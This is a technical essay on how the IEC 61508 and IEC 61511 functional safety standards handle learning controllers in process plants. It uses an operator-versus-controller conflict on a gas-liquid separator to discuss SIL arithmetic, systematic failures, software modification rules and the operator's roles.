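# IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and conflicts between plant operators and learning controllers

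## How a plant is controlled and protected

A gas–liquid separator is a closed vessel that separates a mixture of oil and gas, with the gas leaving at the top and the liquid at the bottom. Suppose the vessel is run by a learning controller, whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error and not only from rules written by engineers. An operator in the control room thinks the liquid level is too high and opens a drain valve to lower it. The controller responds to the falling level by reducing the flow through the main liquid outlet, so the level hardly changes. The sensors, valves and software are all working correctly. Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, specify how electronic safety systems should protect a plant like this, but neither obviously covers a conflict between an operator and a controller when no equipment has failed.

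### The separator and its level

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses such a vessel as an example and assumes that its contents could explode if they escaped into the air. A transmitter measures the liquid level, and a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts a control valve to correct any difference. If the level is too high, some liquid carries over into the gas line, where it can wreck a compressor. If the level is too low, gas blows out through the liquid outlet into equipment that may not withstand the pressure.

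The liquid level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the cross-section of the vessel. In the doctoral thesis *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, Wen (2023) simulated a separator one metre high and one square metre in cross-section, with a target level of half a metre. A net inflow of one litre a second raises that level by a millimetre a second and fills the upper half in a little over eight minutes, roughly the time an operator would have to resolve a disagreement. Wen put the control valve on the inlet, so opening it raises the level, whereas both valves in the operator's case above are on the liquid outlet, so opening either one lowers it.

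### Who acts on it

The basic process control system (BPCS), which includes the level controller, keeps the plant at its targets from hour to hour. IEC 61508 uses a broader term for it, the control system of the "equipment under control", and defines this as a system that responds to signals from the process, an operator, or both. The level reading and the operator's command are therefore two inputs to one system, and the definition does not specify which should prevail when they conflict.

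The operator monitors the plant on displays and steps in when an alarm sounds. The alarm is set at a "high" level, below the "high high" level that triggers automatic protection, to give the operator time to act. The operator can intervene through the basic process control system (BPCS) or, in some cases, by going out and turning a valve by hand. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, points out that operators often depend on the BPCS both to get information and to act, so the two are not fully independent. An operator may therefore have to use the controller's own screens and valves to overrule it.

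The safety instrumented system, or SIS, is separate from both, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It does nothing visible in normal running. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a transmitter that serves only the SIS measures the pressure in a tank. When the reading passes the "high high" limit, the logic cuts the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which makes the large shutdown valve close. A level trip works the same way and closes the inlet. Engineers also choose the devices so that a loss of power has the same effect as a trip, although this causes some needless stops.

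Plants keep the SIS separate from the BPCS because problems often start in the BPCS. If the two shared a transmitter that read too low, the controller would let the vessel fill and the SIS would not stop it. Separation is not possible everywhere. In railway signalling, for instance, control and safety are one system, because almost any failure of normal operation is immediately dangerous. Process plants can usually separate the two, though even there two safety systems sometimes share a shutdown valve.

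When the operator and the BPCS are in conflict, the SIS does nothing until the level reaches a threshold. It then closes the inlet, regardless of the operator's purpose or the controller's target. This limits the harm but does not resolve the conflict. While the level stays below the threshold, the operator and controller can keep working against each other indefinitely, wearing out valves and spoiling the separation.

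Closing the inlet makes a separator safe, but shutting down is not always safe. Lundteigen gives the example of chemical processes that must continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping partway could let it run away. Norway's petroleum rules require that people in the control room can bring a facility to a safe condition manually, without relying on any programmable part. This lets the operator overrule the controller, but it stops production.

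### The vocabulary of protection

A safety function is any task that brings a hazardous process to a safe state or keeps it there. Both a spring-loaded relief valve and an operator who follows a procedure to shut a valve by hand perform safety functions. A safety function carried out by a safety instrumented system (SIS) is called a safety instrumented function (SIF). For example, an SIS may close a separator's inlet when the level is high. A single SIS may perform many SIFs. Functional safety, the subject of both standards, is the part of safety that depends on such systems working correctly when needed.

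Each SIF has a safety integrity level, or SIL, a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the function must be. Higher levels bring stricter rules for hardware, software, tools and working methods. The rules treat failures from hardware wear differently from failures caused by design mistakes. Process plants mostly need only SIL 1 and 2, because several safeguards together reduce the risk. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because it has few other safeguards.

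A demand is an event that requires a safety function to act, such as the level reaching the trip point. The standards separate functions that face at most one demand a year from those that face more, and most process-plant trips are in the first category. If disagreements between an operator and a controller kept driving the separator's level to the trip point, the number of demands would rise even though every device worked as designed.

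Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* describes a protection layer as an independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Examples include the BPCS, alarms with a defined operator response, relief devices, the SIS and deluge systems. The operator and the BPCS thus count as separate layers. Independence means that a fault in one layer should not disable another, but two working layers can still cancel each other out, as happens when the drain valve opens and the outlet closes.

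### Controllers that learn, and controllers that do not

A controller with fixed logic would also counteract the operator, as the learning controller does. The standard choice in process plants is still the PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which sets its valve from three quantities: the current gap between reading and target, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the weight of each. A PID controller with a target level of half a metre will close the outlet when somebody opens a drain. But the operator can know this in advance, and the controller will respond the same way next month.

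A frozen controller has learned its behaviour, for example from plant records or in a simulator, but its parameters stay fixed after approval. An operator may find its response hard to explain because nobody wrote its rule down. The plant may also change after approval, for example when pipes foul or the feed changes, and the controller then works under conditions that its training data did not contain. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a set of slides for an event of the International Society of Automation (ISA), lists such drift among the reasons why training and testing before start-up are not enough.

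The obvious remedy is periodic retraining, in which engineers collect new data, train a new version away from the running plant, test it and swap it in. The slides propose an arrangement of this kind, where a component monitors the AI and a human supervisor controls the updates. The controller's behaviour still changes, but on a known date, so somebody can tell the operators before their shift begins.

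A controller that learns online changes its own parameters from data while it runs the plant, so a response that an operator has come to expect can change within days without anyone releasing a new version. Such controllers are the hardest to fit within the standards. The term "AI" does little to distinguish them, because papers in this field also use it for far simpler machines.

### Three kinds of conflict

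*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) defines human–AI conflict as a difference between the operator and the AI in what they observe, how they interpret it, or what they do. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) describes the same three kinds. "AI" here includes any automatic system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator, and the controller in the thesis's separator is a plain PID. The examples below therefore illustrate the three kinds of conflict but are not evidence about learning controllers.

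In an observation conflict, the operator and the controller have different readings of the same quantity. In one of Wen's simulated cases, sand in the crude oil has fouled the transmitter, which shows the level climbing out of range. The operator sees a normal level on a separate gauge tube and flushes the transmitter, after which the two readings agree again.

In an interpretation conflict, the operator and the controller draw different conclusions about the state of the plant, even where their readings agree. Wen simulated a logic error that made the controller overreact, so that the level swung up and down. The operator saw the swings, misunderstood their cause, and made a wrong correction. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) suggests that such differences arise because people observe with low precision but interpret with comprehensive understanding, while AI observes with high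 precision and interpets by programmed logic. "Programmed" hardly describes a controller that learned its logic from data, and an operator has less basis for predicting what such a controller will do next.

An action conflict occurs when the operator and the controller do different things. In the worst of Wen's cases, the transmitter showed the level rising while the operator saw it falling, so the controller closed the inlet valve as the operator opened it. After about seven minutes the valve failed wide open, and the vessel overflowed twenty seconds later. Wen's model contained no safety instrumented system (SIS). An SIS could have stopped the spill if it had its own inlet valve instead of relying on the control valve, which had failed open.

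Conflicts between an operator and a learning controller often progress from different readings to different conclusions to opposed actions, but they can also begin at interpretation or action. Since 2022, researchers have also studied how to measure these conflicts.

This work's focus on faults fits the learning controller badly. Wen names sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage as the common causes of conflict, and the thesis makes a confirmed fault a precondition of any action conflict. The thesis also requires that the controller have priority at least equal to the operator's, since otherwise the operator could take over. The opening scene contains no fault unless one assumes that the operator is mistaken, which is the point in dispute, so it is a conflict under Wen's definition but does not meet the thesis's precondition. Wen's definition seems the better guide, though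 the list of causes seems too short for controllers that change with experience.

### The two standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable devices, in any industry. It first appeared in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. Four of its seven parts are binding on anyone who claims to comply, and the other three give guidance. A third edition is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. IEC (2016) describes the main part of the second edition of IEC 61511 as the process-sector implementation of IEC 61508:2010.

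In practice, manufacturers use IEC 61508 to develop products and have them certified, while plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to build an SIS from those products and run it. For the separator, the maker of the high-level transmitter follows IEC 61508 and the owner of the vessel follows IEC 61511. One IEC subcommittee, SC 65A, is responsible for both standards (IEC, 2010; IEC, 2016). Its experts come largely from industry. Myklebust and colleagues noted in October 2024 that the convenors for IEC 61508 were from Siemens and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

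No country has to adopt either standard. Omron's *What Is The International Status Of IEC 61508?*, a page of IEC text on an equipment maker's site, describes national adoption as entirely voluntary. IEC committees, however, have to use the first four parts of IEC 61508 when they write sector standards for the kinds of system it covers, except low-complexity ones. Omron's *What Is A Basic Safety Publication?* explains that this is because those parts are "basic safety publications". Those sector standards may well have the same gaps as IEC 61508.

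Outside the IEC, the standards' authority depends on who refers to them. BSI adopted the main part of IEC 61511 unchanged in Britain as *BS EN 61511-1:2017+A1:2017* (2017), and ISA (2018) published it as an American National Standard, but neither step made it law. In Norway, the authority for the petroleum industry refers to both standards as a way to meet its requirements for safety systems, while the directorate for other industries on land does not, and companies there make their own choice. Even without a legal duty to follow the standards, a company may have to show that its systems are safe before it can sell a product or keep a plant running, and companies usually do this by following a recognised standard. In the European Union, manufacturers can also use "harmonised" standards to show that they comply with the relevant legislation.

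### Inside a safety function, or beside one

AI could be used in a safety function or in ordinary control, and the two are easily confused in discussions of AI and functional safety. In a safety function, a trained model would decide when to close the separator's inlet, replacing a fixed threshold. AI used for ordinary control would instead operate alongside a conventional safety function.

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI inside a safety function. She argues that the training data specify such a system only implicitly, that engineers cannot review it as they would ordinary code, and that its behaviour may be hard to predict. Myklebust and colleagues foresee AI within a safety instrumented function (SIF) only in rare cases, and see more promise in AI assistants for tasks such as classifying failures.

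The learning controller on the separator is part of the BPCS, which handles ordinary control. The standards' detailed requirements concern the SIS. They treat the BPCS as a possible source of demands on the SIS and as a protection layer that can earn credit, and IEC's contents list for the current IEC 61511-1 shows a separate clause for the second role. A plant could keep all AI out of its safety functions and still have an operator and a learning controller working against each other on the same vessel.

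## IEC 61508, 1998–2010: random failures, systematic failures and changes to software

Before the 1980s, engineers built the logic of safety systems from electromechanical relays. Relays wear out, but anyone who can read the wiring diagram can work out what they should do. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists did not want them in protective systems. According to Lundteigen, they objected that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it, and that people could change a program more easily than wiring and might add a fault each time. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer these two objections, which someone could also raise about a learning controller today. The catalogue entry for IEC (1998), the first edition's software part, dates its publication to 15 December 1998 and its withdrawal to 30 April 2010,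 when the second edition replaced it.

### Wear and mistakes

The definitions part of the standard, which was in near-final form the year before publication (IEC, 1997), defines a failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. It classifies every failure in a safety-related system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure.

A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" and results from degradation in the hardware, such as a hardened seal or a cracked solder joint. Nobody can predict the day of a particular failure, but equipment made of many parts fails at a predictable rate, so a plant with hundreds of transmitters can expect a fairly steady number of failures a year.

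A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". People can remove it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Suppose a programmer scales the level signal wrongly, so that the high-level trip on a one-metre separator acts at 1.1 metres. The trip will fail every time the vessel overfills, and replacing the logic card with a new one that runs the same program will not fix it. IEC notes that repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and that an engineer can induce the failure by simulating its cause. Under the definition in ISO/TR 12489, an international report on reliability calculations for safety systems, a systematic failure has a probability of one as soon as its conditions hold. IADC, the drilling contractors' association, reproduces that definition on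 its glossary page *Random Failure*.

IEC gives probabilities only to random hardware failures because the events behind a systematic failure are hard to predict. Engineers can estimate the rate of cracked solder joints from past records, but not the rate of scaling errors in a new program. To estimate how often a scaling error would make the vessel overfill, and use that as the failure probability, somebody would have to know about the error, and anyone who knew about it would correct it. IEC therefore deals with systematic failures by prescribing working methods, which get stricter as the SIL rises.

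Human actions are hard to classify as random or systematic failures. IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety-related system, for instance by reading a display and then taking a safety action, and lists human error in specification, design, installation and operation among the causes of systematic failure. ISO/TR 12489 classifies a slip through inattention, stress or tiredness as random. If a tired operator opens the wrong drain valve, the error is a random failure under the ISO report and, since no hardware degraded, a systematic one under IEC 61508. Neither document classifies it as a failure when an operator opens the right valve for a good reason, against a controller that is also doing its job. This omission is serious if, as some accident researchers argue, accidents can happen without any failure.

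### One channel and two

Each SIL corresponds to a band of failure probability, shown below as given by Lundteigen. The middle column applies to functions with at most about one demand a year, and the right-hand column applies to functions with more frequent demands or that work continuously.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
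| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The separator's high-level trip can be treated as a single channel with one transmitter, one logic unit and one valve. Some of its dangerous failures stay hidden until a test or a real demand, because the trip does nothing in normal running. If these failures occur at a rate λ and the time between tests is T, the probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is about λT/2.

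With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and λT/2 is 0.0044. The trip would fail about once in 228 demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. Testing every six months would halve the probability of failure on demand, although the equipment would fail just as often.

The result also depends on how often the plant needs the trip. When demands are rare, the rate of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by 0.0044. At two demands a year this gives 0.0088 a year, which equals the rate at which the channel itself fails dangerously. The true rate cannot go higher, because a trip that has failed to act in a real emergency no longer has a hidden fault. IEC therefore stops using the probability of failure on demand above one demand a year, or above twice the test frequency if that is lower, and uses dangerous failures per hour instead. This channel has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures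 per hour, which puts it at the best end of the SIL 1 band. If an operator and a learning controller worked against each other often enough to push the level to the trip point three times a year, the trip would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1 without any change to its own equipment.

Now add a second channel, so that either one can close the inlet. If the two failed independently, the probability that both had failed at time t would be (λt)², and the average over the year would be (λT)²/3, or 0.000026. That is in the SIL 4 band. But two identical channels on the same vessel do not fail independently. The same dirty crude clogs both transmitters, or the same technician miscalibrates both on the same afternoon. Suppose that 10% of dangerous failures have a common cause and disable both channels at once. The average probability of failure on demand then has two parts:

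- both channels fail separately: (0.9 × λT)²/3 = 0.000021
- one cause disables both: 0.1 × λT/2 = 0.000438

The sum is 0.00046, or about one failure in 2,200 demands, which is SIL 3. The second channel reduces the trip's probability of failure by a factor of nearly ten, whereas full independence would have reduced it by a factor of 170. Common causes account for 95% of the remaining probability. A third identical channel, with the same 10% share, would only reduce the total to 0.00044.

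The calculation alone doesn't justify claiming SIL 3, because an optimistic failure rate gives an optimistic result. IEC 61508 also sets a minimum redundancy, which depends on the share of a device's failures that are harmless or that its diagnostics catch in time. In the table that Lundteigen reproduces, two channels of a complex device such as a programmable controller can reach SIL 3 only if that share is at least 90%. At 75%, they can reach at most SIL 2, whatever the calculated probability.

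### Why a second copy of the software gains nothing

The arithmetic so far covers only hardware, but both channels also run the same program. Suppose, for illustration, that an error makes the program miss one demand in a thousand. Both copies receive nearly the same readings, so when one misses a demand the other does too. The total for one channel is 0.0044 + 0.001, or 0.0054. For two channels it is 0.00046 + 0.001, or about 0.0015, which is back in the SIL 2 band. Adding more copies cannot bring the total below 0.001. If the programs in the two channels failed independently, software errors would add only one in a million.

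Part 7 of the standard, a guide to techniques, therefore recommends different remedies for the two kinds of failure. Its first edition, reprinted in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), recommends redundancy mainly for detecting hardware faults and diversity for detecting software faults. Diversity means implementing one specification several times in different ways and comparing the results. With two versions of a simple trip, the safe arrangement is to shut down if either version calls for it. The guide warns that diversity does not remove design faults from any version or prevent misreadings of the specification. If the specification itself gives 1.1 metres as the trip point, every version will trip at that level.

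Learned software probably gains even less from this. Two neural networks that start from different random values and train on the same plant records are technically different programs. But if a situation is missing from those records, neither network has trained on it, and both may well handle it wrongly at the same time.

### Methods graded by SIL

Since nobody can calculate the software's share with confidence, the standard's tables list methods for keeping it small. The second edition named the result *systematic capability*, a grade from 1 to 4 for how much confidence an element deserves with respect to systematic faults when used according to its safety manual. An element of grade 2 is good enough in this respect for a SIL 2 function. The grade is a judgement about how the element was developed, so nobody can measure it on the finished product. The tables in the second edition still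 give their recommendations by SIL, as the extracts in Lundteigen show.

The lines below come from the first edition's software part, in the 1997 text of IEC (1997).

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular approach | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Fault detection and diagnosis | --- | R | HR | HR |
| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | --- | R | R | R |
| Formal methods, in architecture design | --- | R | R | HR |
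| Artificial intelligence - fault correction | --- | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | --- | NR | NR | NR |

HR means highly recommended, and a developer who omits such a method has to document why and agree the reason with the assessor. R is a weaker recommendation, and a dash means no recommendation for or against. NR means "positively not recommended", but a developer can still use the method if they justify it to the assessor in the same way. IEC also concedes that no algorithm can combine the methods correctly for every application, so a lot depends on the assessor.

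The second edition added some informal guidance on how thoroughly to apply each method. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), a guide for software assessors, reproduces this guidance's three-level scale. The lowest level has few or no objective criteria for success, as in field trials or tests based on judgement. The middle level has objective criteria, such as how much of the program the tests exercised. The highest level requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The lowest level is enough for SIL 1 and SIL 2, which cover most process-plant functions. The assessor's independence also rises with the SIL, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

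A neural network could pass a field trial, but most of the other methods work only if somebody can read the program. The 1997 text requires developers to check source code against its design, by inspection and similar means, before testing it. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, concludes that the techniques of the 2010 edition do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

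Under the first edition's Part 7, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted it, engineers can also use statistics from a software module's service history to justify trusting it, without reading its code. Showing with 95% confidence that a module fails less than once in 100 demands takes 300 operational runs, because a module that failed once in 100 demands would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate below one in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000 runs. The specification must stay unchanged throughout, and the history must cover at least a year with no safety-related failure and come from a known pattern of demands.

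A frozen controller could in principle collect such a history, although Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety software is still controversial. A controller that learns online could hardly do so, because after each update the earlier runs are evidence about a previous version.

### "Artificial intelligence - fault correction"

The table entry on artificial intelligence has had a lot of attention for its length because it is the software tables' only mention of AI. In the 1997 text it reads "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The second edition seems to have kept the entry. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports the same grades for IEC 61508-3:2010 and quotes a sentence from clause C.3.9 of the 2010 Part 7 that matches clause C.3.12 of the first edition.

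Analog Devices reads the entry as covering AI in general, with AI not recommended above SIL 1 and no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further and argues that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, though she bases this on properties such as predictability rather than on this entry.

The narrower reading, that the entry covers only AI used to correct faults, fits the text much better. The entry appears in a table on software architecture, next to other ways of keeping a system running after a fault. The explanation in Part 7 describes software that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance and supervision while the system runs. The software's rules "might be derived directly from the specifications", as in the expert systems of the 1980s, which is nearly the opposite of learning from data. The two references are a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook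 on expert systems. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) warns in its summary of the later edition that the references in Part 7 may not represent the state of the art.

Another entry in the same table is even harder to reconcile with a general rule against AI. IEC recommends a safety bag, a separate computer that monitors the main one and stops it from doing anything unsafe, at SIL 2 to 4. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text cites only one work for this technique, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*. A committee that meant to discourage all AI above SIL 1 would be unlikely to have recommended a technique on the basis of that paper.

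The "not recommended" rating probably reflects the risk of automatic correction itself. The AI clause refers to a warning, under error-correcting codes, that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to repair it. A program may guess wrong when it corrects a corrupted level reading, whereas a trip to the safe state is usually harmless.

The entry therefore does not cover a neural network that decides when to trip, let alone one that controls the level in a separator. Analog Devices' conclusion may still be nearly right in practice, but only because such a network cannot satisfy the methods for ordinary software. A developer would have to justify departing from one line of a table under the broad reading, but has to find substitutes for most of the tables under the narrow one. Under either reading, the tables do not apply to the learning controller in the basic process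 control system (BPCS), because they cover safety-related software. They would apply only if the plant assigned the controller a safety function, which IEC 61508 allows.

### Changing approved software

Under IEC 61508, software, unlike hardware, "is not capable of being maintained" and "is always modified". A technician can restore a worn valve to its original condition, but any work on a program produces a different program. The standard's rules for modification follow from this distinction.

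A change can begin only with an authorised request that describes the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis to decide whether the plant needs a new hazard and risk analysis and which development stages they must repeat. If the change affects functional safety, they go back to the appropriate stage and redo everything after it. They plan the work, including who will do it and how much to retest, and keep a log with the results of the repeated checks.

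IEC 61508 highly recommends impact analysis and re-verification of the changed module at every SIL. It recommends re-verifying other affected modules at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2 upward. It makes no recommendation about revalidating the complete system at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4.

Periodic retraining fits these rules fairly easily, because each new version of the controller is one change, with one request, one analysis and one round of tests. An organisation cannot apply the same rules to online learning, because a controller that updates its parameters once a minute makes 525,600 changes a year, too many to authorise and analyse individually.

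Whether each update counts as a modification depends on whether the parameters are part of the software or data that it uses. The stated aim of the rules covers "corrections, enhancements or adaptations to the validated software", with no minimum size. In plants, the threshold for a modification is low. Lundteigen lists a new setpoint, which is a single number, among the changes that may send a team back to an earlier hazard analysis.

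A defender of online learning could reply that the 1997 text has separate rules for "modifiable parameters". Developers must protect these parameters against unreasonable values, corruption and unauthorised changes, which implies that authorised people may change them within limits. The defender could then treat the learning rule and its limits as the approved software, and each update as ordinary operation.

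That works only if somebody has checked the controller's behaviour across everything the limits allow. This is feasible for a PID controller, which has three adjustable weights. An engineer can test all eight combinations of their highest and lowest values, and some points in between. A small neural network with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such combinations, a number with more than 300 digits. Aviation researchers have faced the same problem. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with an adaptive control system, designed to let the pilot keep normal control if the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Ladkin quotes two specialists who in 2010 described the usual check on such neural controllers as a simulation "over an exhaustive state space" by the Monte Carlo method. But the Monte Carlo method draws random samples, so it cannot be exhaustive for a network of any size.

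IEC's own text also undermines the idea that parameters are only data. A note on application data gives the example of instructions for a numerically controlled machine tool, and adds that in other contexts this data would count as a program. The weights of a neural network are an even clearer case, since they determine nearly everything the controller does. It therefore seems right to treat each online update as a modification unless the developer has verified in advance every behaviour the updates can produce. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469's guidance on AI in safety functions, similarly warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the function's behaviour moves steadily away from what people tested.

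With a safety bag, engineers could approve a fixed monitor that blocks unsafe commands and let the controller go on learning without a new request for each update. The monitor is meant to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, "not necessarily correct". On the separator, a fixed safety instrumented system (SIS) already does something similar. But a monitor of this kind acts only when the plant is close to danger. Before that point, the controller could learn to counteract the operator more strongly each time the operator opened the drain, and neither the monitor nor the modification rules would prevent it.

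The modification rules affect a controller in the BPCS only indirectly, because IEC lists changes to the plant or its use among the reasons for modifying a safety system. If a controller learned behaviour that caused more frequent trips, that would be a reason to review the SIS, but someone would first have to notice the trend and connect it with the learning.

### Whether a learned error is a systematic failure

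Suppose a frozen controller has learned from three years of plant records in which no slug (a large plug of liquid) reached the separator. When a slug does arrive, the controller wrongly closes the outlet instead of opening it, even though all the equipment is working.

This looks like a systematic failure. The controller's parameters are fixed, so the same sequence of readings will lead to the same mistake, and an engineer can reproduce it in a simulator. Fixing it requires retraining the controller on data that includes slugs, which is a change to the design; new hardware would not help. IEC's examples of what causes systematic failures begin with human error in the safety requirements specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards' 2024 text explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data and the loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) take the place of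 a formal specification. On that account, choosing records without slugs is a specification error.

The objection is that a failure, by definition, ends the ability to perform a *required* function. With a conventional trip, an engineer can point to the line of the specification that the program violated. A learned controller has no such lines because the information is spread through the training data, which the same text calls a significant problem for verification. If nobody specified what to do about a slug, closing the outlet did not violate a requirement. The controller did not lose an ability either, since it had never been able to handle slugs.

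Most of this objection can be answered from IEC's definitions. According to a note, some functions consist of behaviour to avoid, and such behaviour is a failure when it occurs. Engineers can therefore write "never close the outlet while the level is above 0.8 metres" without specifying anything else about the controller, and any breach of that rule is a failure, whatever caused it. If they forget to write the rule, the omission is an error in the specification. The definitions also include design faults that exist before anything has failed, which covers an ability the controller never had. A dangerous learned error in a frozen controller inside a safety function is therefore a systematic failure.

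The classification does little to help engineers prevent such errors. IEC 61508 calls for the graded methods to address systematic failures, and these methods depend on explicit specifications and readable code. The 2024 text itself argues that AI needs additions to the existing catalogue of measures.

Online learning fits the definition less well. The controller's mistake still has a cause, but that cause includes everything the controller had learned by then, so an engineer can reproduce the mistake only with a saved copy of the parameters. The next update may remove the error, or bring back an old one, without anyone deciding to change the design. Under the definition, only a modification can eliminate a systematic failure. A controller that corrects itself therefore fits only if each update counts as a modification, and in that case the controller is making modifications that nobody has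 authorised.

In the conflict over the drain valve, the controller holds its target level, as required, and the operator acts deliberately and for a reason, so neither a random hardware failure nor a systematic failure has occurred. Retraining the controller to hold the level better would make the conflict worse. If somebody had written a requirement that the controller must give way, or at least raise an alarm, when an operator acts on the same vessel, ignoring the operator would be a systematic failure with a fairly obvious remedy. But IEC 61508 calls for a safety requirements specification only for safety functions, and an ordinary level controller has none. The hazard analysis team could still raise the conflict, since its analysis covers the control system as well as the vessel.

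## IEC 61511, 2003–2017: the operator's place in the standard

In a process plant, the hazard analysis that might identify the drain-valve conflict follows IEC 61511, which was first published in 2003, with a second edition in 2016 and an amendment in 2017. According to the scope of the current edition, the design of a safety instrumented system (SIS) must take human factors into account, but the standard "does not place any direct requirements" on the individual operator or maintenance person. Both statements were in the 2003 text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted unchanged, although the one on human factors then referred to the design of a single safety instrumented function (SIF).

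The standard puts the duties on the company. An operator who misreads a level has broken no clause, so an assessor looks at the display, the training and the procedure. The 2003 text requires designers to allow for human capabilities and limitations and to follow good practice for displays and controls. The plant has to train operators on the SIS in their area: where it trips, what it does then, which hazard it protects against, and when to use the bypass and manual shutdown switches. Because these requirements concern only the SIS, an operator could complete the training without learning how the level controller reacts to an open drain. If the controller changed with experience, that lesson would soon be out of date anyway.

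"Human factors" is also a loose term. Wiggins (2024), in *Human Factors in Functional Safety Assessment*, argues that IEC 61508 can seem to take a mechanistic view of people because it leaves out failures caused by stress, fatigue or poor motivation. The criticism probably applies to IEC 61511 as well. But a rested, motivated operator can still disagree with a controller, so covering those failures better would leave such disagreements unaddressed.

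### Three roles for an operator

An analyst can count an operator as a cause of a demand, as a protection layer, or as part of a safety instrumented function (SIF). *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article by Rajeshkumar M. (2026), explains what each role requires.

An operator causes a demand by acting, or failing to act, in a way that moves the plant towards danger. The hazard analysis has to list human errors among the factors behind each hazardous event, and the analyst gives each error a frequency. Rajeshkumar M. suggests 0.01 a year for a simple task with a good procedure, 0.1 for a moderately complex one, and 0.3 to 1 for a complex or stressful one.

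Whether the operator at the drain valve has made an error depends on the edition. The 2003 text defines human error as an action or inaction that produces an unintended result. Read literally, this means the operator makes an error whenever the controller cancels the effect of the drain, because the operator intended the level to fall and it did not. The 2016 text instead refers to an "inappropriate" result and also covers intended actions. Applying this definition requires someone to judge whether the level needed lowering, but it provides no criteria for that judgment.

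As a protection layer, the operator responds to an alarm and stops the problem from getting worse. Rajeshkumar M. lists four conditions, taken from American guidance. The person who responds must not be the person who caused the problem. The response must fit within the time available. The alarm must be clear, with a written procedure and a trained operator. The plant must also have evidence that operators can carry out the response. Even then, the usual credit is no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

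The time condition is hard to meet on a small vessel. Rajeshkumar M. gives 10 to 15 minutes as the response time that standards specify, but would credit a two-minute response if tests showed that operators could manage it. In a separator with a cross-section of one square metre, an alarm at 0.7 metres and a trip at 0.9, a net inflow of one litre a second raises the level from alarm to trip in 200 seconds. At a quarter of a litre a second, the rise takes a little over 13 minutes, which is within the 10 to 15 minute range.

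The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines "process safety time" as the period from a failure in the process or the basic process control system (BPCS) to the hazardous event. When an operator and a controller work against each other and nothing has failed, this period has no defined start.

An example in Rajeshkumar M.'s article shows how easy it is to overlook the independence condition. An operator mistakenly closes a tank's feed valve, which happens once in ten years, and a low-level alarm sounds. The analyst credits the response to the alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk. If the company tolerates one accident in 1,000 years, the SIF can fail on at most one demand in ten. But the example does not specify whether a different operator answers the alarm. If the same operator does, the response gets no credit, and the SIF can fail on at most one demand in a hundred.

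An operator is part of a safety instrumented function (SIF) when the function needs a person to carry it out. Rajeshkumar M. gives the example of an operator who notices a leaking flange and rising pressure, and presses a shutdown button before the automatic trip acts. The button, its wiring, the logic, the procedure and the training are then part of the SIF, and engineers have to validate them. The 2003 text also requires engineers to specify the availability and reliability of the operator's action and include it in the performance calculation. In the 2016 definition of a safety instrumented system (SIS), IEC reduced this to a note that an SIS may include human action, with a reference to an ISA technical report.

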